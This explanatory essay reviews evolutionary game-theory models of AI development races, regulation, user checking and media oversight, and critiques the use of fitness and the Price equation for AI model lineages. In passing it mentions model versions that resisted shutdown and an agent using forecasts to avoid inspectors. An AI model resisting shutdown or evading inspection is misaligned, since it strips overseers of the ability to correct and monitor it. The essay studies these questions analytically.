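Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which the first of two teams to complete a fixed number of development rounds wins a prize. A safe team pays for precautions in every round. An unsafe team skips them and works s times as fast, but with probability p it loses everything in a disaster. The teams also share a small market income in each round. If inspectors catch an unsafe team, it loses its income for that round.

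The teams belong to a population of 100. Now and then, one team compares its payoff f_A with another team's payoff f_B, and copies that team's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A)))

With β = 0.1, a team has a 73 percent chance of copying another team that earns 10 more, and a 50 percent chance of copying one that earns the same. Very rarely, a team tries a strategy at random.

Suppose the prize is 10,000 and a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it. The market income is only 4 per round in total, so it hardly matters. Two safe teams finish together and share the prize, which gives each of them 50 per round. If s = 1.5, two unsafe teams finish in 67 rounds and each earns 75 per round if they avoid disaster. An unsafe team racing a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 150 per round, and the safe team gets nothing. The table multiplies the unsafe teams' earnings by 1 − p to allow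 for disasters.

| Chance of disaster | Each of two safe teams | Unsafe team against a safe one | Each of two unsafe teams | Strategy that prevails | Better for all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 30 | Unsafe | Safe |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 15 | Safe | Safe |

Teams earn more if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 50 is greater than 75(1 − p), or in general when

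p > 1 − 1/s

which is 33 percent here. To find out which strategy prevails, Han and colleagues compare what each earns on average against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe team averages (50 + 0)/2, and an unsafe one (150 + 75)(1 − p)/2. The safe strategy does better when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

which is 78 percent. In a large population, the strategy that passes this test takes over from the other more often than the reverse.

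Regulation helps when the chance of disaster is between the two thresholds, 33 and 78 percent. At 60 percent, an expected fine of just over 20 per round would make safety prevail and raise every team's earnings from 30 to 50. Above 78 percent, safety prevails without regulation. Below 33 percent, enforcing safety lowers the teams' earnings, for example from 60 to 50 when the chance of disaster is 20 percent. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that wins.

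The outcome also depends on how many teams are safe at the start. When the chance of disaster is 70 percent, a lone unsafe team among safe ones earns 45 while the safe teams earn 50, and a lone safe team among unsafe ones earns nothing. Both strategies are therefore evolutionarily stable. Under the replicator equation, safety spreads only if more than 82 percent of teams are already safe, so a temporary rule that raised the share above that level might be enough for safety to keep spreading after the rule ended.

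### When less monitoring pays

If the prize is very distant, market income matters most. Suppose safety costs 1 per round, the chance of disaster is 20 percent and inspectors catch unsafe teams half the time. Two safe teams earn 1.0 each per round, and two unsafe teams earn 1.2 each. When a safe team faces an unsafe one, the safe team earns 1.8 and the unsafe team 0.96, because the safe team gets the whole market whenever inspectors catch its rival. Each team therefore earns more by being safe, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if neither were safe. Without inspections, unsafe development would prevail and each team would earn 1.6. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases less monitoring and more risk-taking would improve social welfare.

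This welfare is only the developers' average payoff, however. Han and colleagues also tested disasters that hurt the rival team, but their model doesn't include the public. In the short race with a 20 percent chance of disaster, being unsafe earns each team an extra 10 per round. If a disaster did outsiders harm equivalent to more than 50 per round, the expected harm would exceed this gain.

Han and colleagues also include conditionally safe teams, which start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. In a long race without inspections, these teams outcompete unsafe ones once the chance of disaster exceeds 25 percent, even though unsafe development is better for all teams until that chance reaches 50 percent. But the payoffs don't include disaster risk for a conditionally safe team that has turned unsafe. If it bore the same risk as its rival, its threshold would also be 50 percent,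 and regulators would have no conflict to resolve.

### Users who stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds users, who deal with the same developer for ten rounds, and defines trust as checking less often. Some users check every round and stop using a product that proves unsafe. Others cut back to checking a quarter of the time after three safe rounds, and some never check.

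A sale is worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs 0.5. If no users check for safety, a safe developer earns 3.5 per round and an unsafe one earns 4 minus any penalty, so safe developers earn more only if the penalty exceeds 0.5. Users who check can make up for a weak penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer sells to such a user only once in ten rounds and averages 0.39 per round. But once all developers are safe, users who never check are better off than those who do. With these payoffs, unsafe developers again earn more than safe ones when about 89 percent of users have stopped checking.

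In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers quickly became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a checking cost of 0.5, safety and checking rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers became unsafe and users then abandoned AI. In the infinite-population version of the model, raising the penalty afterwards doesn't reverse the collapse, because developers without users never face the penalty but would still bear the cost of safety.

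### Journalists as regulators

In practice, users often rely on others to check for them. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, model four populations: users, developers, regulators and commentators, such as journalists. Commentators can pay to investigate, or guess and be wrong with probability w. If all users follow their advice, investigating pays when

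w × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating

If guesses are wrong half the time, the penalty is 1 and an investigation costs 5, the reward has to exceed 9.

When commentators reliably investigate developers, no one buys unsafe products. Developers then act safely even though regulators stop spending money on enforcement, so Balabanova and colleagues call the media a form of "soft" regulation. When commentators investigate regulators instead, strict regulation is still necessary.

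The first result depends on w staying fixed. If nearly all products were safe, a commentator could recommend everything and rarely be wrong. With a reward of 5, a penalty of 1 and a cost of 0.5, investigating would be worthwhile only while more than one product in 12 was unsafe. Commentators would therefore investigate less as their reporting made products safer, much as users check less when their checks succeed.

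### Regulating AI-generated misinformation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance*, apply the replicator equation to firms that publish true or false information, users who adopt or ignore it, and regulators who may or may not act. A state in which firms publish the truth, users adopt it and regulators act is stable if three conditions hold:

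1. For firms, the regulator's reward for truth and fine for falsehood, plus the market income from truth and the loss of reputation from falsehood, exceed the cost of producing true information.
2. For users, the value of true information plus the loss from ignoring it exceeds the cost of adopting it.
3. For regulators, the benefits of acting plus the losses from not acting exceed the cost of acting.

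In Li and colleagues' model, curbing misinformation requires both regulation and market incentives only when each is too weak by itself. Their stability conditions therefore don't support their general conclusion that neither can work alone. The first condition is a sum, so one large term can satisfy it. In one of their successful simulations, the reward is 1, the fine is 10 and true information costs 10 to produce, so regulation covers the cost without market incentives. They also derive conditions under which truthful publishing is stable with no regulator acting.

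The payoffs also leave out revenue from false information, which is an important motive for publishing it. Firms in this model publish it only to save money, because it earns them nothing even when users believe it. If falsehoods attracted paying readers or advertisers, the incentives to publish the truth would have to be larger.

### Language models in the players' roles

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues replaced the players in the equations with language models. Three agents played a user, a developer and a regulator, and each saw the payoffs for every combination of choices. All three ran on either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large.

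When users knew nothing about the regulator, evolutionary theory usually predicted that they would adopt AI while developers cut corners and regulators stayed lenient. GPT-4o users, however, mostly refused to adopt it, even in a case where unsafe AI was worth 0.8 to them and refusing was worth nothing. When users could base their decision on the regulator's reputation, GPT-4o agents became more trusting and compliant, but with Mistral Large, users refused, developers cut corners and regulators were lenient. In ten-round games, GPT-4o developers and regulators began cooperatively and then became less so, whereas cooperation among Mistral agents fell and then recovered.

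Buscemi and colleagues hypothesise that the models absorbed attitudes to regulation from their training data. The same two models also played the game with commentators. Regulators mostly stayed lenient even when commentators investigated them, which the theory had not predicted.

None of these agents copied a more successful one, so the experiments don't test whether imitation produces the outcomes the equations predict. They are better evidence of how a language model might act if a firm or regulator asked it for advice. Buscemi and colleagues warn against automating governance, and the disagreement between the two models supports that warning, since the advice could depend on which model was used.

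### Do AI firms behave like this?

Only a handful of laboratories compete to build the most capable AI, far fewer than 100. The finite-population formulas still work for small numbers, but they give different results. If the race model has only five laboratories, which still compete in pairs, the threshold above which safety prevails rises from 78 to about 85 percent. A laboratory can't race against itself, so in a small population each one meets rivals of its own kind less often. That helps unsafe laboratories, which do best against safe ones, and hurts safe laboratories.

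Modellers can also use a network to limit which firms interact. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends the race model to unequal settings, using only the always safe and always unsafe strategies. Even with a network, the predictions describe the average over a very long run in which strategies replace one another many times, whereas a race for a decisive prize might happen only once, leaving no earlier races to learn from.

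The equations assume that firms decide whom to imitate by comparing average payoffs that already account for the risk of disaster. Real firms see individual results, and none would survive to learn from a disaster that destroyed the whole industry. If the chance of disaster were 90 percent, one unsafe team in ten would still survive, and against a safe rival it would earn 150 per round, three times what each team earns when both are safe. Firms that copied the most visible winner would copy this survivor, even though the model predicts that safety prevails at this level of risk.

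Firms also plan ahead, so they could switch to safe development as soon as a regulator announced a credible fine, whereas imitators switch only after safe rivals have done better. Firms in the dilemma zone could also agree to be safe and pay for inspections of one another, since each would earn 50 instead of 30. Bashir and colleagues partly address the lack of planning by modelling players that learn from their own trial and error, and report that the results support their main findings. But these players still have to experience an outcome before they respond to it.

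The payoffs are assumptions too. In the short race, the thresholds don't depend on the size of the prize, but they do depend on s, the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones, which nobody has measured. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If unsafe teams are 10 percent faster, the lower threshold is 9 percent and regulation helps. If they are twice as fast, the threshold is 50 percent and regulation reduces the teams' earnings.

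Han and colleagues built a theoretical model because data on the race are hard to get, and they present it as a baseline for thinking about regulation. Balabanova and colleagues add that AI may have changed by the time good data arrive, so policymakers need a way to compare mechanisms now. This is a reasonable defence, since a model can rank two policies correctly even if it doesn't forecast the effects of either accurately. But the ranking depends on the payoffs, as the example with s shows. Balabanova and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of payoffs to count the possible balance points in their model. Modellers could use the same method to find out how often one policy beats another and which payoffs reverse the ranking.

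## Which errors recur when these models are applied to AI?

Drawing thousands of random payoffs shows how much a result depends on its inputs, but every draw uses the same equations, so more draws won't help if the equations describe the wrong process or a term means something other than the modeller thinks. A few such errors recur throughout the field, from family trees of released models to games between firms.

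### Calling whatever spread "fit"

Suppose one base model has more fine-tunes than its rivals, and an analyst says this is because it was fitter. If the only evidence of its fitness is the number of fine-tunes, the explanation is circular, because the analyst would have called a rival fitter if that rival had the most fine-tunes.

Defining fitness as the expected number of descendants avoids circularity, because a unit can leave more or fewer than expected. If developers choose at random among 1,000 identical models and produce 1,000 fine-tunes in a year, about 368 models will have no fine-tunes and about four will have five or more. Those four have the most descendants but are no fitter than the rest, and they should average one fine-tune each the next year.

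An analyst could therefore estimate fitness in one year and use it to explain what happens in the next. This can still fail if models attract developers simply because they are already popular. Suppose two identical models start with one child each, and each new developer picks a model with probability equal to its share of the children so far. In 40 percent of cases, one model ends up with more than 80 percent of the children. Early success predicts later success here, even though the models are identical. To show that a trait raises fitness, researchers would have to compare models that are equally popular initially, or persuade a platform to randomise the order it lists them in.

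Calling trained weights "fit" can also add little to a description of training. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, Erden (2025) treats a network's random starting weights as a pool of variation, and gradient descent as selection that amplifies "beneficial" weights until the "fit" configurations stabilise. "Beneficial" has a definite meaning here, because beneficial weights are those that reduce error, which a researcher can calculate before a training step. But calling the final weights fit doesn't explain why they survived. To explain that, a researcher would have to identify the favoured patterns early in training and check that they persist. Erden also notes that this kind of selection doesn't repeat, because nothing creates new variation on top of the trained structure.

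### Using the Price equation as a forecast

The Price equation splits a change that has already happened into selection and transmission. Suppose the share of models that refuse dangerous requests rose by five points last year, with selection adding eight points and transmission subtracting three. These figures add up by construction, and they don't imply another five-point rise next year. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the same point about songs that people pass on. Every number in the equation was already known, and the covariance may differ in the next cultural generation.

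Critics have concluded that the Price equation is useless. Frank quotes Nowak and Highfield, who wrote that it can fool people into believing they have built a model. He replies that he had himself called it a mathematical tautology years earlier, meaning that it expresses one quantity in two ways, as much useful mathematics does. The equation uses the links between one generation and the next. Following a population through many generations also requires the later links, so in his view, whether anyone can do it depends on the assumptions they add.

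van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, makes a more specific criticism. Biologists often write the covariance of fitness and trait as

Cov(f, z) = β Var(z)

where β is the slope of the best-fit line of fitness on the trait, and then interpret β as the trait's effect on fitness. Van Veelen simulated 27,500 parents with trait values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and an expected 1 + z² offspring each. The true linear coefficient was therefore zero, but the fitted slope was 0.984. With this slope, the Price equation still balanced exactly.

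Suppose z is an AI model's score on a coding test. If scores are evenly spread, the slope is twice the average score. It is therefore 0.4 among weak models that score between 0 and 0.4, and 1.6 among strong models that score between 0.6 and 1. An analyst who applied the weak models' slope to the strong ones would underestimate selection by a factor of four, even though the same rule connects scores to descendants in both groups.

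Van Veelen shows that every statistical model of fitness with a constant and a linear term has its own Price-like equation. All of these equations balance for any data, so balancing doesn't show that a model is right. He recommends choosing between models with ordinary statistical tests. One sign of a good choice is that the coefficients stay constant when the make-up of the population changes. *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* makes a harsher criticism, that users of the Price equation force non-linear relationships into straight lines.

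The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that the equation is an identity, and van Veelen accepts that even the wrong version gives the correct direction of selection for the generation it describes. Frank defends using the equation for bookkeeping and for finding general relationships, but his defence doesn't extend to inferring causes or making forecasts from a fitted slope. LaGatta, who extends the equation to far more general settings, also says it can't provide biological insight without models or data.

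Many AI models also have no parent, whereas the standard equation assigns every descendant to an ancestor. Frank describes an extension by Benjamin Kerr and Godfrey-Smith that adds a term for newcomers. In simplified form, if a fraction u of the new population has no ancestors,

Δz̄ = (1 − u)(selection + transmission) + u(newcomers' average − old average)

Suppose last year's models refused 60 percent of dangerous requests on average. This year, four-fifths of the models are their descendants, which refuse 58 percent, and the other fifth are new base models, which refuse 80 percent. The average changes by 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 20, or +2.4 percentage points. An analyst who assigned every model to an existing family would attribute this improvement to selection or inheritance, although it came entirely from the new base models.

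### Confusing fitness with reward, usefulness and welfare

Writers on AI evolution often slide between four quantities that need separate measurements.

| Quantity | What it means | Example for a customer-service model |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward | The score that training tries to raise | Raters' marks for its answers |
| Usefulness | What the buyer gets from it | Complaints it resolves |
| Fitness | Its expected number of descendants | Models that developers build from it |
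| Human welfare | Its effects on everyone | Benefits to the firm and its customers, minus harm to others |

One error is to mistake other processes for selection. Rana and Singh's proposal lists rewards and benchmarks together as selection pressures, which helps an assessor who wants to overlook nothing. But if a reward only changes the weights of one network, while a benchmark decides which of ten networks a developer releases, only the benchmark selects between networks. Gardner similarly warns that not every covariance describes selection. For example, a covariance between refusal and downloads describes selection only if downloads lead to descendants, or if the modeller counts each download as a descendant.

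Computer scientists add to the confusion by using "fitness" for the score in an evolutionary algorithm. *Self-Concern Across Scales* points out that designers choose what this score measures. The score doesn't have to match the number of offspring. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, an agent became less likely to be chosen as a parent the more working children it had, even if its score was high.

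Competition could bring the four quantities closer together, since customers drop models that don't help them and developers stop building on models that don't sell. But the links would have to be very strong to guarantee even a positive correlation between reward and welfare. Suppose the correlations between reward and usefulness, usefulness and fitness, and fitness and welfare are each 0.7. The correlation between reward and welfare could still be anywhere from −0.73 to 1. If each link were 0.9, it would be at least 0.22. A researcher who wants to know whether selection benefits people therefore has to measure welfare directly, including effects on people who never use the model.

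### What evolutionary language suggests

Biological words can also obscure who is making the decisions. "The model evolved resistance to shutdown" suggests an animal adapting to its surroundings, whereas "The developer kept three of ten versions, and two of the three resisted shutdown" describes the same event and makes clear that the developer did the selecting.

Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, examines evolutionary language in three fields: evolutionary computing, artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in machines) and research on existential risk. Researchers in these fields have long drawn on evolution to design algorithms and predict how they will change. Some go further and imagine AI as a non-human species under the same evolutionary pressures as organisms. Nugen argues that this presents AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals and separates biological ideas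 from wider scholarship on evolution. Audiences may then misunderstand both AI and biology, which could affect how people treat machines. Nugen recommends that researchers consider the limits of each analogy and work with other disciplines to prevent misinformation.

This criticism concerns how people describe the models, which doesn't affect whether the equations are correct. The Price equation, for example, doesn't require its units to be organisms. In *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, Reydon (2025) addresses the broader question of when a field that borrows evolutionary theory can meaningfully count as evolutionary.

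One error is to treat every report of AI systems copying themselves as a report of evolution. In Quillette, Boudry introduces evolving AI with Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who splits an enchanted broom with an axe and finds that both halves keep fetching water. The brooms multiply, but as long as they are all alike, selection cannot favour one over another. Boudry introduces variation when he adds that, under Darwinian evolution, the copies best at escaping destruction would go on to reproduce. One practical check is to replace each biological word with the counts it stands for.

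### Parameters that the data can't determine

Suppose an analyst counts the agents on a platform that starts with 100, and fits a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.1 per step. The early counts contain almost no information about the carrying capacity.

| Step | Capacity of 10,000 | Capacity of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 267 | 272 |
| 20 | 695 | 738 |
| 30 | 1,687 | 2,005 |
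| 50 | 5,999 | 14,626 |
| 100 | 9,955 | About 688,000 |
| Long run | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

After ten steps, the two populations differ by less than 2 percent, yet their final sizes differ a hundredfold. In practice, the analyst would also have to estimate the growth rate, which makes the two capacities even harder to tell apart. With a growth rate of 0.0983, the larger capacity also gives 267 agents at step 10, and the two curves never differ by as much as one agent before then, so better counting can't separate them at that stage.

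Outside information, such as a limit of 20,000 agents on the platform's servers, can let the analyst reject the larger capacity without waiting for growth to slow. The analyst could also ask a question that doesn't depend on the capacity, such as how many agents there will be in five steps. The critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model has a similar weakness, since tiny differences in measured success rates change it enormously.

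Adding terms to a model makes it more flexible but requires more data. When van Veelen fitted an unnecessary squared term, it did little harm because its estimated coefficient was −0.016, close to the true value of zero. But he had data on 27,500 parents, whereas a study of competition between AI models may have data on only three releases.

### When fitness changes as fast as the population

Biologists picture fitness as a landscape in which height represents the fitness of each combination of traits, and selection moves the population uphill. A population reaches a peak only if the peak moves slowly enough.

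Suppose users prefer answers of a certain length, and a model's fitness falls off around that length in a bell curve of width s. If lengths vary among models with variance V and models pass their length on faithfully, selection closes a fraction

k = V/(V + s²)

of the gap between the average and the ideal in each generation. If the ideal length changes by v words per generation, the gap stops growing when the distance that selection covers equals the distance that the ideal moves, at v/k words. With k = 0.04 and an ideal that falls by two words per generation, answers stay 50 words too long. An analyst who assumed that the population had reached its peak would mistake users' preferences of 25 generations ago for their current ones.

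The replicator equation remains valid when fitnesses change, but forecasting with it then requires a second model of how they change. Fitted coefficients can change even when the landscape doesn't. In the coding example, the fitted slope rose from 0.4 to 1.6 because the scores changed, while the rule for fitness stayed the same. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by comparing populations with the same mix of scores at different dates. If the slopes still differ, the landscape itself has changed.

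The units can also change within a generation. Rana and Singh cite *Continual Harness*, a 2026 work in which an agent revised its prompt, subagents, skills and memory during a single uninterrupted run. If someone copies such an agent after a week, its offspring inherit the notes it has at that point. A heredity study would have to record the parent's traits when the copy is made, because the parent may have behaved quite differently at the start of the week.

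### Units that respond to the forecast

An AI agent, unlike a bacterium, may read a forecast of its own behaviour and change its plans, so publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose an operator predicts from past data that 80 percent of agents will choose server A over server B. If the operator publishes this forecast, some agents will avoid A because they expect a queue. If each percentage point in the published forecast drives away half a percentage point of the agents, a forecast of y percent leads to 80 − 0.5y percent choosing A. Publishing 80 percent then results in only 40 percent choosing A, whereas a published forecast of 53.3 percent would be accurate.

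Finding such a self-consistent forecast requires knowing how strongly the agents respond to it, and assumes that they don't care whether it is right. If an agent trying to avoid inspection had a forecast of where inspectors will look, it would go somewhere else. Inspectors can deal with this by choosing servers at random, because the agent then can't work out which server is safe even if it knows how they choose.

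People also respond to forecasts, which makes warnings hard to judge afterwards. Müller and colleagues compare the danger from evolvable AI to the situation before Covid-19, when scientists knew how animal viruses could reach people and stricter regulation could have limited the risk. If regulators act on a similar warning about AI and no disaster follows, the warning may look mistaken even if it helped prevent one. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating in advance what they expect with and without regulation.

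### How to test a proposed model

In the opening example, customers' preference for models that refuse dangerous requests can't preserve the trait, because too many fine-tuned descendants lose it. A researcher testing this claim on real models would first define the unit, which could be a released file of weights whose parent is the model that the developer trained further to make it. The researcher should choose the unit and the length of a generation before looking at the results, since a different choice of unit can reverse a trend.

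To measure heredity, the researcher would give parents and children the same refusal test. Comparing their public descriptions, as the large study of Hugging Face did, isn't enough. Frank gives a version of the Price equation that uses the slope h of offspring on parent:

Δz̄ = h Cov(f, z)/f̄ + E(Δz)

In the example, refusing models start at 10 percent and have 1.2 times as many descendants as others, and a fifth of those descendants lose the trait, so h is 0.8. Selection contributes 0.8 × 1.76, or +1.4 points, and the average change from parent to child contributes −2.0 points, so the share falls by 0.6 points to 9.4 percent. This second term counts every parent equally, however many children it has. Frank warns that this can mislead when some individuals would pass on a trait badly but never reproduce. Since many released models have no children, the original version, which gives more weight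 to parents with more children, may be safer.

The researcher would next estimate fitness from an earlier period than the one the mathematical model has to explain. If 500 refusing models had 600 children, and 500 other models of similar size, age and popularity had 500, the refusing models' relative fitness is 1.2. Matching the models this way guards against counting self-reinforcing popularity as fitness, though it can't rule out every other difference between the groups.

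A difference in the number of children can also arise by chance, and *Natural Selection beyond Life?* notes that such luck can inflate the covariance in the Price equation. The researcher should therefore calculate how much change drift alone would produce, for example by shuffling the refusal results among the parents thousands of times and recalculating the covariance each time. Each parent should keep its real number of children, because these numbers are very uneven and unevenness increases drift. Suppose half of 1,000 parents refuse dangerous requests. If each parent has one child, the refusing parents have half of the children after every shuffle. If one parent has half of all the children and the others share the rest equally, every shuffle puts the refusing parents' share about 25 points above or below one half.

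Finally, the researcher would fix all the estimates and predict data that nobody has yet examined. In the example, the share of refusing models should fall from 10 to 5.7 percent over ten generations. If every child's parent were drawn at random, drift alone would typically move the share by about 3 points in a population of 1,000 models and by about 1 point in a population of 10,000, so the predicted fall of 4.3 points would stand out only in the larger population. The prediction should also be more accurate than simpler ones, such as no change or a continuation of last year's trend. If it succeeds on one platform, the researcher could test it on another with a different ranking page and different customers, to see whether the estimated fitness depends on the models themselves or on the platform.
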